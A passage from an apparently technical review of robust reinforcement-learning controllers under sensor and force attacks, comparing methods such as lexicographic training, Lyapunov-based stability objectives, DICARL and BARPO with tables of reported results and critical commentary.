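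They compared this version with the smoothness penalty at a fixed weight, training every controller for 2 million steps. For each method and robot, they then ran 2,328 learned attackers with different settings. The table gives the natural return and the lowest return among three families of attack. The tolerance is whichever of 10%, 20% and 50% worked best for each robot.

| Robot | Fixed weight | Learned weight | Tolerated loss | Measured loss |
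|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 50% | 4% |
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 20% | 53% |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 10% | 33% |

The learned weight gave much better results under attack on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper it lost more than a third of the natural return without improving results under attack. The measured losses were unrelated to the tolerated ones, so in practice the tolerance η has to be tuned like the weight it replaces, though it does not depend on the units of the reward. A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results across the robots and the two versions that use one.

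### Putting performance first

The limits described so far require a designer to know what is acceptable, whereas lexicographic training needs only an order of priority and a tolerance. The algorithm first finds the highest return it can reach, then looks for the most robust controller whose return is within the tolerance of that value. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to false readings.

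They describe the disturbance by probabilities T(y|x) that the controller reads y when the true state is x. A deliberate attacker who always reports the same false reading in a given state is a special case, with a probability of 1 for that reading. In state x, the disturbed controller chooses action u with probability

π_T(u|x) = Σ_y T(y|x) · π(u|y)

The robustness regret is the return lost to the disturbance:

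ρ(π,T) = J(π) − J(π_T)

A controller with zero regret is maximally robust. Any constant controller, one that uses the same action probabilities for every reading, has zero regret. Averaging identical probabilities leaves them unchanged, so the disturbance has no effect whatever T is. The drone controller with k = 0 is an example, and with a = 1.2 it lets the drone drift away. If robustness had first priority with no tolerance, training could settle on such a controller. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore put return first.

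Since the real disturbance is unknown, training uses a substitute, such as uniform noise. The controller acts on true readings throughout training. For states it visits, the program also draws a noisy reading and penalises the difference between the action probabilities for the two readings. This penalty pushes the controller towards behaving the same way in every state, which is robust to any disturbance, but the priority on return keeps it from becoming fully constant.

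Let K₁ be the return and K₂ the negative of this penalty. The controller's parameters θ and the multiplier λ change according to

θ ← θ + (β₁ + λβ₂)·∇K₁ + β₂·∇K₂

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(k̂₁ − tolerance − K₁))

where ∇ denotes the direction of steepest increase, β₁, β₂ and η are step sizes, and k̂₁ is the estimated return that training reaches for the first objective alone. Suppose k̂₁ is 0.91 and the tolerance is 0.01. If the return drops to 0.85, λ rises by 0.05η and shifts the next updates towards return. Once the return is back above 0.90, λ falls and the robustness term has more influence.

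If the underlying algorithm converges to the highest return, this procedure converges to the controller with the smallest penalty among those within the tolerance. For neural networks, the result holds at best near a local optimum. The result also applies only to the penalty under the substitute noise, which is a stand-in for the regret.

How much robustness the tolerance allows depends on the task. For the drone with a = 0.8, the gain k = 0.8 gives the fastest convergence, with a contraction factor of 0 and a lasting error of 0.8ε. A designer who accepts a factor of 0.2 can lower the gain to 0.6, but this only reduces the error to 0.75ε. Reducing it to 0.5ε requires a factor of 0.6. A tight tolerance is a good choice only where a small loss of performance greatly improves robustness.

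### Results in grid worlds

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent has to reach a target. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing it must avoid lava, and in DynamicObstacles it must avoid moving objects. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch in front of it, and the noise alters the numbers that encode what each cell contains. They required the return to remain at about 99% of its best value. (The text gives the tolerance itself as 0.99 of the best return, which would permit almost any loss, but it also states the aim of deviating as little as possible.)

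The table gives median rewards over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The last two columns show the lexicographic method trained with uniform and with normally distributed noise.

| Task and test condition | PPO | SA-PPO | Lexicographic, uniform | Lexicographic, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap, no noise | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LavaGap, uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
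| LavaCrossing, no noise | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LavaCrossing, uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| DynamicObstacles, no noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles, uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

On DynamicObstacles, the lexicographic method earned more than three times the reward of plain PPO under uniform noise and lost no reward without noise. On LavaCrossing, it lost 2% without noise, slightly more than the tolerance, though this is well within the variation between training runs.

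The version trained on uniform noise had an advantage because the test used the same noise. The version trained on normally distributed noise lacked that advantage and still beat SA-PPO on all three tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead over SA-PPO came from setting priorities, because the two methods also use different penalties. SA-PPO penalises the response to the worst reading, while the lexicographic method penalises the response to a random one.

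All of these tests used random noise in environments with a handful of discrete actions. None included a physical control task or an attacker who searches for the worst sensor reading. The Hopper results showed that such an attacker can do far more damage than random noise of the same size.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a second objective, which penalises the loss of return caused by a change of action instead of the change itself. A critic estimates how much return the controller would lose if noise affected its action in the current state only. The controller can then respond differently to two readings if confusing them would not reduce its return. They tested this objective with A2C, a simpler algorithm than PPO. On DynamicObstacles, it scored 0.56 under uniform noise and 0.91 without noise, compared with 0.43 and 0.88 for the penalty on changes of action. On the two lava tasks,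 it scored slightly lower than that penalty under uniform noise. The objective requires an accurate critic, and they have no proof that training with it converges.

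## Making stability an explicit objective

A controller can earn a high return without being stable, partly because later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99 and the same reward at every step, everything after step 500 makes up only 0.7% of the total, so a drone that hovers perfectly for 500 steps and then flies away loses almost none of its return. A controller may also balance a machine when sensor readings are accurate but topple it when they are slightly false, and the return measured without an attack doesn't reveal this.

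Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared two controllers that swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. One was an ordinary neural network, and the other had a built-in Lipschitz bound of 4, so its action could change by at most four times as much as its reading. Without an attack, their returns were −153 and −157, respectively. Barbara and colleagues then searched for the sensor errors, no larger than 0.11, that would reduce the return most. Under this attack, the ordinary controller could no longer hold the pendulum upright, while the bounded one let it wobble only slightly. The bound limits the change in action to 0.44, whereas the ordinary controller has sharp boundaries where its torque flips between +1 and −1. Neither controller had trained under attack. Tightening the bound to 3 harmed performance,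 so it must be chosen carefully.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that learned controllers can be chaotic, even when their reward looks robust. In a chaotic system, a tiny change in the state leads to a very different path. The paper adds a training penalty on the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which neighbouring paths separate. The penalty makes paths converge, but ensuring that they converge on the target requires a Lyapunov function.

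### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The number decreases at every step unless the machine is already at the target. If such a function exists, the machine returns to its target, much as a marble in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom. The designer can therefore check single steps instead of simulating every possible run.

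For the unstable one-variable drone with a = 1.2 and a gain of k = 0.7, V(x) = x² works as a Lyapunov function. Each step halves the distance to the target, so a drone that starts 4 metres away has V = 16, then 4, then 1. If an attacker can shift the reading by up to one metre, the next distance can be as large as 0.5·|x| + 0.7. From 4 metres this gives 2.7, and V still falls, to 7.29. From 1 metre it gives 1.2, and V rises from 1 to 1.44. At 1.4 metres the largest possible next distance is also 1.4, so V only guarantees that the drone returns to within 1.4 metres of the target.

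Guarantees against false readings usually take this form, which control engineers call practical stability or, in a closely related version, uniform ultimate boundedness. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) establishes uniform ultimate boundedness for a line of vehicles whose radio messages an attacker falsifies, using a controller that involves no learning. No controller can guarantee a distance below 1.2 metres for this drone, but in special cases a controller can guarantee that a machine returns to the target itself. The error in the reading may shrink to zero as the machine approaches its target, or the machine may settle by itself, so that the controller can ignore small readings.

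### L2 gain

The L2 gain compares energies, where the energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. If the output's energy is never more than λ² times the disturbance's energy, the L2 gain is at most λ. If the same drone is at its target and its reading is off by one metre for a single step, it moves 0.7 metres away, then returns to 0.35, 0.175 and so on. The squares of these distances add up to 0.65, compared with 1 for the false reading. The ratio is higher when the false reading persists, because the distance approaches 1.4 metres and each step then adds 1.96 to the output's energy for every 1 it adds to the disturbance's. No other pattern gives a higher ratio, so the L2 gain is 1.4.

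A Lyapunov function can prove such a limit. It may rise during an attack, but only by a limited amount:

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ λ²δ² − x²

where δ is the error in the reading. Adding this up over a run that starts at the target gives the limit on the energies, because V starts at zero and never becomes negative. For the drone, V(x) = 2x² satisfies the inequality with λ = 1.4.

The L2 gain limits the total energy of the drone's deviations, not their peak size. An attacker who could concentrate the energy of a hundred one-metre errors in a single reading would make that reading wrong by 10 metres and push the drone 7 metres away, although the energy ratio would still be only 0.65. A designer concerned about collisions therefore also needs an attack budget for each reading or a separate safety limit.

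### A constraint on both the controller and the attacker

Learning to topple an unstable machine is easier than learning to balance it. If the training attacker knocks a pendulum over at the start of every run, the controller gets no practice at keeping it upright. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, address this with a method called DICARL, which applies an L2-gain condition to both sides:

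average of F(s′) − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖ω‖ − ‖r‖)

Here F is a Lyapunov function that a neural network learns, ω is the attacker's disturbance and r is the reward, which takes the place of the distance x. One round goes as follows:

1. The controller and the attacker act together in the simulator, and the program records the run.
2. The program updates the controller and the Lyapunov network.
3. It updates the attacker while the Lyapunov network stays fixed.

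Both the controller's and the attacker's updates subtract α times the violation of the condition from the usual objective. This is meant to reward the controller for steadying the machine and discourage the attacker from destabilising it completely. The printed algorithm never adjusts α, so the constraint acts like a fixed-weight penalty.

The theory doesn't fully cover DICARL, so the case for the algorithm depends on its experiments. An L2-gain condition keeps the output small, which makes sense if the output is an error but not if it is a reward that training tries to increase. The proof also requires F to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, but the network learns to predict the advantage, which averages to zero and so is often negative.

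Those experiments used four simulated machines. During training, the attacker pushed on parts of the machine's body. For testing, Zhai and colleagues removed the attacker and multiplied the masses of two body parts by factors from 0.1 to 1.9, in 100 combinations. The table shows the number of combinations in which each controller failed in fewer than 2% of runs. In NR-MDP, the attacker disturbs the motors. "Random masses" controllers were trained directly on the range of masses used in the test.

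| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no attacker | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| NR-MDP | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| DICARL | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

DICARL did best on three machines and nearly matched the best on the fourth. Its lead over RARL, the same kind of training without the stability condition, was large only on Hopper. When Zhai and colleagues raised the limit on the attacker's force, RARL's performance on both pendulums collapsed past a certain limit, while DICARL withstood stronger attackers. On HalfCheetah, which is hard to knock over, the force made little difference.

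They also trained a controller in a flight simulator and put it on a real quadcopter without further training. Its average error, on a normalised scale, was lower than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32), but higher in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). The quadcopter also flew through two racing gates while carrying up to 99 grams of extra load.

### Forces and false readings

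DICARL trained under attacks on the machine's dynamics, and none of its tests falsified a sensor reading. Whether such training helps against sensor attacks depends on the machine. Suppose an attacker pushes the one-variable drone with a force that moves it by up to W per step. The lasting error is then W/(1 − |a − k|), compared with kε/(1 − |a − k|) for a false reading. The numerators differ because the controller multiplies a false reading by its gain k, but not a force.

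| Gain k (a = 0.8) | Lasting error under a force | Lasting error under a false reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5W | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.67W | 0.67ε |
| 0.8 | W | 0.8ε |

With a = 0.8, training against forces would favour k = 0.8, which has the highest exposure to false readings in the table. With a = 1.2, k = 1.2 gives the smallest lasting error under both forces and false readings. Robustness to forces is therefore more likely to carry over to false readings on machines that need constant correction, such as an upright pendulum, than on machines that settle by themselves.

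The training procedure could carry over more easily. The attacker's output ω could be an error in the reading instead of a force, and the Lyapunov network could still use the true state, which is available in simulation. The designer would have to choose a new λ, because no controller of the drone with a = 1.2 can bring the gain from false readings below 1.2. The cost-to-disturbance ratio in *Taming the Adversary* (2026) is related to the condition but looser. It is motivated by the same control theory but has no formal guarantee.

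### Stability as a training loss

DICARL still maximises reward. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, drop the controller's reward altogether and train it to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions. Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, is the average over sampled states of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) + V(0)²

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes under the current controller and attacker. A state where V is positive and falling adds nothing to the first two terms. If V is rising at a rate of 0.2, the state adds 0.2.

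Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the program keeps the attacker fixed and adjusts the controller and V to lower the risk, while also searching for states that violate the conditions and adding them to the sample. In the second, the attacker learns by PPO to drive the machine away from its target. Its reward could be, for instance, the squared angle of a pendulum. The attacker changes physical quantities such as mass, pole length, friction or gravity. If the equations of motion are unknown, the program first trains a network to predict the machine's motion, and the attacker adds errors to the predictions.

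Wei and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a car following a circle and a two-link pendulum. They compared it with the same Lyapunov training without perturbations, Lyapunov training under random perturbations, RARL, and a conventional method that plans ahead under bounded disturbances. The tests used random perturbations larger than those in training and perturbations from the learned attacker.

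The new method reached the target in every task, and did so faster than the other methods. RARL and the planning method never stabilised the two-link pendulum, and Lyapunov training without perturbations also failed to do so when the learned attacker was active. On the single pendulum, the new method also reached the target when the controller acted every 0.1, 0.005 or 0.001 seconds instead of every 0.01, while RARL did not. Wei and colleagues present these results as curves and heatmaps, without a table of numbers. They also tested all the controllers against the learned attacker that their own controller had trained against, which gave their controller an advantage.

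They write that the learned controller is theoretically guaranteed to be stable, but the Lyapunov theorem requires the conditions to hold at every state, not just at sampled ones. A low risk is also weak evidence on its own, because a function V that is zero everywhere has zero risk but does not establish stability. A proof requires an exhaustive check, and *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) adapts neural-network verification tools to perform it. The paper also covers controllers that work from sensor outputs, whereas earlier neural Lyapunov methods mostly gave guarantees only for controllers that know the full state.

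Like DICARL, this method trains against attacks on the dynamics while keeping the sensor readings accurate. Its loss would have to change to handle sensor attacks. A pendulum can still balance upright when its mass or length changes, so V can still decrease everywhere else. But a false reading can make the controller push a machine away from its target even when it is already there. For the drone with a = 1.2, no controller and function V could satisfy the Lyapunov conditions under the worst false readings, because satisfying them would guarantee a return to the target, which those readings prevent. The loss would have to exempt a region around the target from these conditions.

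### How much data a robust certificate needs

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, use a condition with such an exemption (they are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who introduced the smoothness penalty). They don't train a controller. They take a system that already runs and learn a certificate, a Lyapunov function that should satisfy

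V̇ ≤ −ηV + ν

along every disturbed path. With η = 0.4 and ν = 0.1, V must fall whenever it is above 0.25, and below that it may rise.

The certificate comes from n recorded paths, so it may fail on a new one. Without disturbances, the probability of failure shrinks roughly in proportion to k/n, where k measures how flexible the family of candidate functions is. Zhang, Tu and colleagues prove that the rate is the same, up to constants, with disturbances. The disturbance adds a term of order 1/√n to a quantity that is already about √(k/n). Ignoring constants, the original term is about 100 times larger than the added one if k is 10,000.

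The result depends on strong assumptions. The system's state must be fully observable, and the candidates must include a valid certificate. Undisturbed paths from different starting points must converge exponentially, and the effect of any disturbance must fade at some rate ρ. If disturbances grow in proportion to the state, the budget ε must also satisfy γε < ρ, where γ (not the discount factor) measures how strongly disturbances affect the path. For example, in the system ẋ = −ρx, a disturbance of εx makes the state grow exponentially when ε exceeds ρ. The constants in the theorem grow without limit as γε approaches ρ, so "the same rate" can still require far more data.

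A test on a hanging pendulum with friction compared an ordinary certificate with a robust one, each trained on 1,000 starting points with η = 0.4. The pendulum was then disturbed in four ways, including a 10% increase in its mass and length. At η = 0.4, the ordinary certificate held on none of the disturbed paths and the robust one held on all of them. The robust certificate was trained with an approximate attacker, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

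These disturbances again act on the dynamics, but the result carries over fairly well to sensor attacks on a finished controller. If the controller has a Lipschitz bound L, a false reading can change its action by at most Lε, which has the same effect on the machine as a disturbance of the commands. For the one-variable drone, this disturbance is at most kε. A certificate that covers all disturbances of that size therefore also covers the sensor attack, though it may be stricter than necessary. The approach doesn't help if the controller is chaotic, because its paths don't converge.

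### Stability in the reward

The simplest way to include stability is to reward it. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards on a simulated process with one state, whose speed of response varies. The learned part adjusts the settings of a conventional controller rather than commanding the process directly. The conventional controller is either a PID controller, which reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, or a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead.

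Here e is the error in following a reference signal, and I is its accumulated sum. The rewards differ in the term shown below, and all subtract penalties for large or abrupt commands. The last column shows how Garcés and colleagues rank the rewards.

| Reward | Performance term at step t | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | κ(Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ), with V = e² + λI² | 1 |
| Exponential | −(exp(α·∣e∣) − 1) | 2 |
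| Progressive | κ(eₜ₋₁² − eₜ²) | 3 |
| Linear | −α·∣e∣ | 4 |

The attacks target the sensor channel. One adds a steadily growing error to the reading, another adds strong random noise, and a denial-of-service attack freezes the reading at its last value. Ordinary noise, delays and lost readings occur throughout. No attacker searches for the most harmful reading. Garcés and colleagues don't make clear whether the attacks were active during training or only in the tests.

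They report that the Lyapunov reward gave the best resilience, with low tracking error, and that training with the progressive and linear rewards converged faster but produced controllers that were less resilient to attacks. The predictive controller trained with PPO and the Lyapunov reward was the most resilient combination, although predictive controllers took longer to train than PID controllers. The results appear as radar charts, without numbers for the size of the differences.

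The ranking says little about Lyapunov functions as such. The progressive reward is the Lyapunov reward with λ set to zero, so the two differ only in the accumulated error I. Neither requires V to fall at every step. If the error goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, the progressive term is −3κ and then +3κ, and the detour costs nothing before discounting. With discounting, the Lyapunov term amounts to an ordinary penalty on V, since

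Σ γᵗ⁻¹(Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ) = V₀ − (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ⁻¹Vₜ, summed from t = 1

and the controller can't influence V₀. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalising accumulated error than for a stability guarantee.

Adaptive capacity, one of the resilience measures, is also questionable. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error after recovery to the squared error before the attack, with negative values set to zero. A controller that returns exactly to its former accuracy therefore scores 0, while one whose squared error was ten times larger before the attack than after recovery scores 0.9.

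Accumulated error can also mislead a controller under attack. If a sensor reading is off by a constant ε, a controller that eliminates the accumulated error brings the reading to the target and leaves the true output ε away from it. If the attack keeps growing, the true output moves further and further from the target. Garcés and colleagues define the error using the measured output but don't specify whether their scores use the true output or the falsified reading. If they used the falsified reading, a low tracking error could mean that the attack had succeeded.

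### Stability proofs against learned attackers

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Secure Robot Learning Framework for Cyber Attack Scheduling and Countermeasure*, combine a learned attacker with a stability proof and a real vehicle. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who surveyed attacks on reinforcement learning.) A conventional controller steers a car-like robot along a path. An attacker reads the robot's sensor data and learns to add false values to the speed and steering commands. A second controller then trains against the finished attacker and learns to add corrections. Its critic Q doubles as a Lyapunov function. It must lie between two positive multiples of the tracking cost C and fall on average:

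E[Q(next step) − Q(this step)] ≤ −β·E[C]

If these conditions hold, the expected tracking cost shrinks exponentially to zero. In simulation and on the real robot, the attack pushed the robot off circular and figure-of-eight paths, and the corrections brought it back. A small error remained in simulation, so the learned critic probably didn't satisfy the conditions exactly. The correcting controller also worked against random attacks and attacks that depended on the robot's state. *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar Lyapunov-based method, and its test cases include controlling a satellite's orientation. Both methods train under attacks on the commands rather than the sensor readings.

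A proof of this kind covers only the attacker present in training. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that an earlier learned defence has a stability proof, but its effectiveness against other attack patterns is unknown. The paper adds that allowing sensor attacks enlarges the set of possible attacks and makes it harder for learning to converge.

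*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) trains a controller on false sensor readings, but it uses "stability" to mean that voltages stay within limits, not that a Lyapunov function decreases. The controller sets inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries in a power network once an hour. Its reward subtracts penalties for voltage deviations, power losses and frequent switching, so stability is one term in a weighted sum. From episode 1,000 of 9,000 onwards, the training program shifts voltage readings by up to 10% of the nominal value with a probability of one half. It stores the false reading in place of the true next state. The critic therefore learns the value of the state that the false reading describes, not the damage that a misled controller would do in the true state.

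They also compared two attacks of equal budget. One takes a single large step along the gradient, and the other takes 20 small steps.

| Attack | Reward | Voltage violations per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 0.54 |
| Single step | −23.34 | 2.50 |
| 20 steps | −19.96 | 4.53 |

The 20-step attack caused nearly twice as many violations as the single-step attack but reduced the reward less. A designer who picked the training attacker by its effect on reward would have chosen the single-step attack, which does less harm to the voltage.

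## Choosing how strong the training attack should be

A controller learns little about resisting attacks if the training attack is too weak, but an attack that is too strong can keep it from learning its task. In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared the two extremes by training controllers for four simulated robots with ordinary PPO and with a version that maximises only the return under the most harmful sensor reading the program can find. The table shows the natural return (without an attack), then the lowest average return under six kinds of attack.

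| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Worst-case | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

Ordinary training produced controllers with high returns that collapsed under attack. Those from worst-case training lost much less under attack but performed poorly without one. On Ant, the worst attack reduced the worst-case controller's natural return by less than 4%. Li and colleagues measure robustness by this percentage, which can make a controller that ignores its sensors look better than it is. On Hopper, one of the attacks raised the worst-case controller's return from 2,101 to 3,156, so training had clearly left it far from its best behaviour.

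### Why worst-case training gets stuck

PPO changes the controller in small steps, each meant to raise the return. Progress ends at a stationary point, a controller that no small change improves, even though a very different controller may perform much better. Li and colleagues prove that worst-case training approaches a stationary point, but not that it finds the best controller. Their proof assumes that the return varies smoothly with the network's parameters, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for neural networks.

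Ordinary training can also get stuck in a local optimum, but worst-case training can create new ones because it scores each controller by its return under attack. Robust controllers score nearly as high as they would without an attack, while fragile ones score much lower. If the path from one robust controller to a better one passes through fragile ones, the score now falls along the way before it rises, so training can get stuck at the first controller.

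Li and colleagues construct an example with two states and two actions, in which the attacker can report either state as the other. The first action is best in both states, so the best controller always chooses it, with or without an attack. This controller has an average return of 1.03, compared with −0.65 for one that never chooses the first action.

Suppose training starts at p = q = 0. Without an attack, it can first raise q to 1, which lifts the return to 0.23, and then raise p. Under attack, raising q alone lowers the return. The attacker swaps the two readings, so the controller uses the higher probability in state 1, where the first action does harm as long as the controller rarely chooses it in state 2. If p and q rise together, the swap has no effect, but by the formulas Li and colleagues give for this problem, the return falls to about −0.94 near p = q = 0.35 before it climbs to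 1.03. The return falls at least that low on every path to the best controller, so a learner that accepts only improvements stays at −0.65. In a simple problem of this kind, about a third of starting controllers got stuck at such a point.

Nobody has shown that the same controller is best with and without an attack for the four robots, so some of the lost return could come from a real conflict between the two objectives. But if another method finds controllers that do better both without an attack and under the same attacks, then worst-case training must have failed to find better controllers that exist.

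### Training against the largest change in action

Li and colleagues propose such a method, bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization (BARPO). The controller still maximises its return under attack, but the attacker has a separate goal, which is to find the reading that changes the controller's action probabilities most. The same setup would be ordinary training if the attacker's goal were to leave the reading alone, and worst-case training if it were to minimise the return. BARPO's attack is the maximal action difference attack (MAD), which was a weak test of robustness in other experiments.

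One round goes as follows:

1. The controller runs in the simulator without an attack, and the program records states, actions and rewards.
2. The program estimates each action's advantage, as in ordinary PPO.
3. For each recorded state, a noisy gradient search looks for the permitted reading that changes the action probabilities most.
4. The program computes PPO's objective as if the controller had received that false reading. Suppose an action with a positive advantage has a probability of 0.4 given the true reading and 0.2 given the false one. The update then tries to raise the 0.2.
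5. It adds this attacked objective, multiplied by a weight κ, to PPO's ordinary objective and updates the controller.

The attack budget ε grows from zero to its final value over the first three quarters of training. Training takes about twice as long as with ordinary PPO.

SA-PPO, the smoothness-penalty method, searches for the same kind of reading but penalises any change in action, whereas BARPO penalises only changes that lead away from rewarding actions.

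The worst-case version differs from BARPO in step 3, where it searches for the reading that makes a good recorded action least likely, or a bad one most likely. It can therefore pick different readings for different actions in the same state, although a real attacker has to choose a reading before the controller acts. This extra freedom may make training harder than the max-min problem requires.

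Li and colleagues justify BARPO's attacker with a theorem that if an attacker lowers the return by small gradient steps, the lost return is at least proportional to the resulting change in action probabilities. The theorem supports BARPO less than they suggest, because it assumes the attack is already harmful. It does not show that the largest change in action does harm, and for the one-variable drone that change is sometimes harmless.

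The experiments are more convincing. Li and colleagues trained 17 controllers for each combination of method and robot, and the table gives the natural and worst-case returns of the median controller. The fourth row shows BARPO without PPO's ordinary objective in step 5.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
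| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO, attacked objective only | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Even without the ordinary objective, BARPO beat worst-case training on both measures on all four robots, so worst-case training had missed controllers that perform better even in the worst case. The difference was largest on Humanoid, where worst-case training reached a natural return of 551 and BARPO without the ordinary objective reached 6,177.

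Adding the ordinary objective to worst-case training is a simpler but only partial remedy. On Ant, it raised the natural return from 1,709 to about 5,390 but lowered the worst-case return from 1,648 to 1,185.

BARPO's lead over the established methods is less secure. SA-PPO had a higher natural return on Walker2d and Ant. On Ant, SA-PPO also did better under five of the six attacks. BARPO ranked higher in the table only because of the sixth, the learned attack PA-AD, under which SA-PPO's return had a standard deviation of 1,620. On Hopper, BARPO's lead in worst-case return was 4%. Only the median controller of each method faced the two learned attackers, which were usually the most damaging, so these figures don't show how much the result varies between training runs.

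The baselines also did worse here than elsewhere. In Liang and colleagues' own tests, WocaR's worst-case returns were higher than BARPO's are here on all four robots. The figures are not directly comparable because each group trained its own controllers and attackers, but BARPO's large lead over WocaR may be partly due to a poor reproduction of WocaR.

A weaker training attacker removes some of the bad stationary points, but the designer still has to balance natural return against worst-case return. BARPO also needs a weight, κ, for this. On Ant, lowering κ from 1 to 0.1 raised the natural return from 5,024 to 5,596 but cut the worst-case return from 2,825 to 439. On HalfCheetah, the same change raised the natural return from 3,843 to 5,133 but cut the worst-case return from 3,436 to 749.

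### Leaving part of the return within reach

BARPO changes what the attacker looks for, but the attacker's errors can still be equally large in every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* argues that the right size depends on the situation. A robot on open ground can recover from a badly wrong position reading, but on a narrow bridge the same error may make crossing impossible. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, a full-strength attack there prevents the controller from ever learning to reach the goal.

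The rule limits the attack so that a fraction α of the gap between the nominal and worst-case returns remains achievable:

achievable return under attack ≥ worst-case return + α·(nominal return − worst-case return)

All three terms refer to the best controller for their respective conditions, starting from the current state and action. If the nominal return is 100 and the worst-case return is 20, α = 0.6 allows only attacks under which a return of at least 68 is still achievable.

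This rule can still favour safer routes. Suppose a second route has a nominal return of 90 and a worst-case return of 40. Compared with the first route, it loses 10 without an attack and gains 20 in the worst case. A controller trained under the strongest permitted attack chooses the second route approximately when the gain exceeds α/(1−α) times the loss. Here the gain is twice the loss, so the controller chooses the second route at α = 0.6, where the factor is 1.5, but the first at α = 0.7, where it is 2.33.

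The best controllers are unknown during training, so the practical algorithm uses a slowly updated copy of the current one:

1. A critic estimates the return that this copy would get after an attack of a given size in the current state.
2. The program tries 40 sizes, from the maximum down, and finds the largest that leaves the required return.
3. It draws the actual size at random, such that only 1% of draws exceed the size from step 2.
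4. A separate attack method chooses the direction of the error, for example by following the critic's gradient.
5. The program updates the controller and the critic on the resulting runs.

Step 3 uses an exponential distribution, so the average attack is only about a fifth of the size found in step 2. The copy may also perform much worse than the best possible controller under the attack, so the rule preserves roughly what the current controller can achieve rather than what is achievable in principle.

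The experiments started from a HalfCheetah controller trained for 20 million steps without an attack. After another 30 million steps of adversarial training, values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across the range of attack sizes tested, and 0.6 worked best. Controllers trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Drawing the size uniformly at random gave broader robustness, but the controller trained with α = 0.6 generally had higher returns, both with and without an attack. At a few attack sizes, a controller trained for that size did slightly better than the α = 0.6 controller.

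The evidence is limited to one robot, three training runs per setting and attacks planned one step at a time. No learned attacker was used, so it is unknown whether these controllers would withstand errors planned over a whole run. The results appear as curves without exact figures.

### Making the attacker pay for force

*Taming the Adversary* limits the attacker through its objective. The attacker pushes the machine with a force w, and the method, CoDRA, divides the machine's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared force:

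E[Σ γᵗcₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ‖wₜ‖²]

Here cₜ is an ordinary control cost, such as the squared angle of a pendulum, not a count of safety violations. The controller is trained to lower the ratio and the attacker to raise it. The program uses the logarithm of the ratio, so relative changes matter. If the attacker increases all its forces by 10%, the squared force rises by 21%, and the ratio rises only if the cost increases by more than 21%. For a fixed attacker, the controller's updates point in the same direction as in ordinary cost minimisation, so the ratio affects the controller only through the attacks it is trained against.

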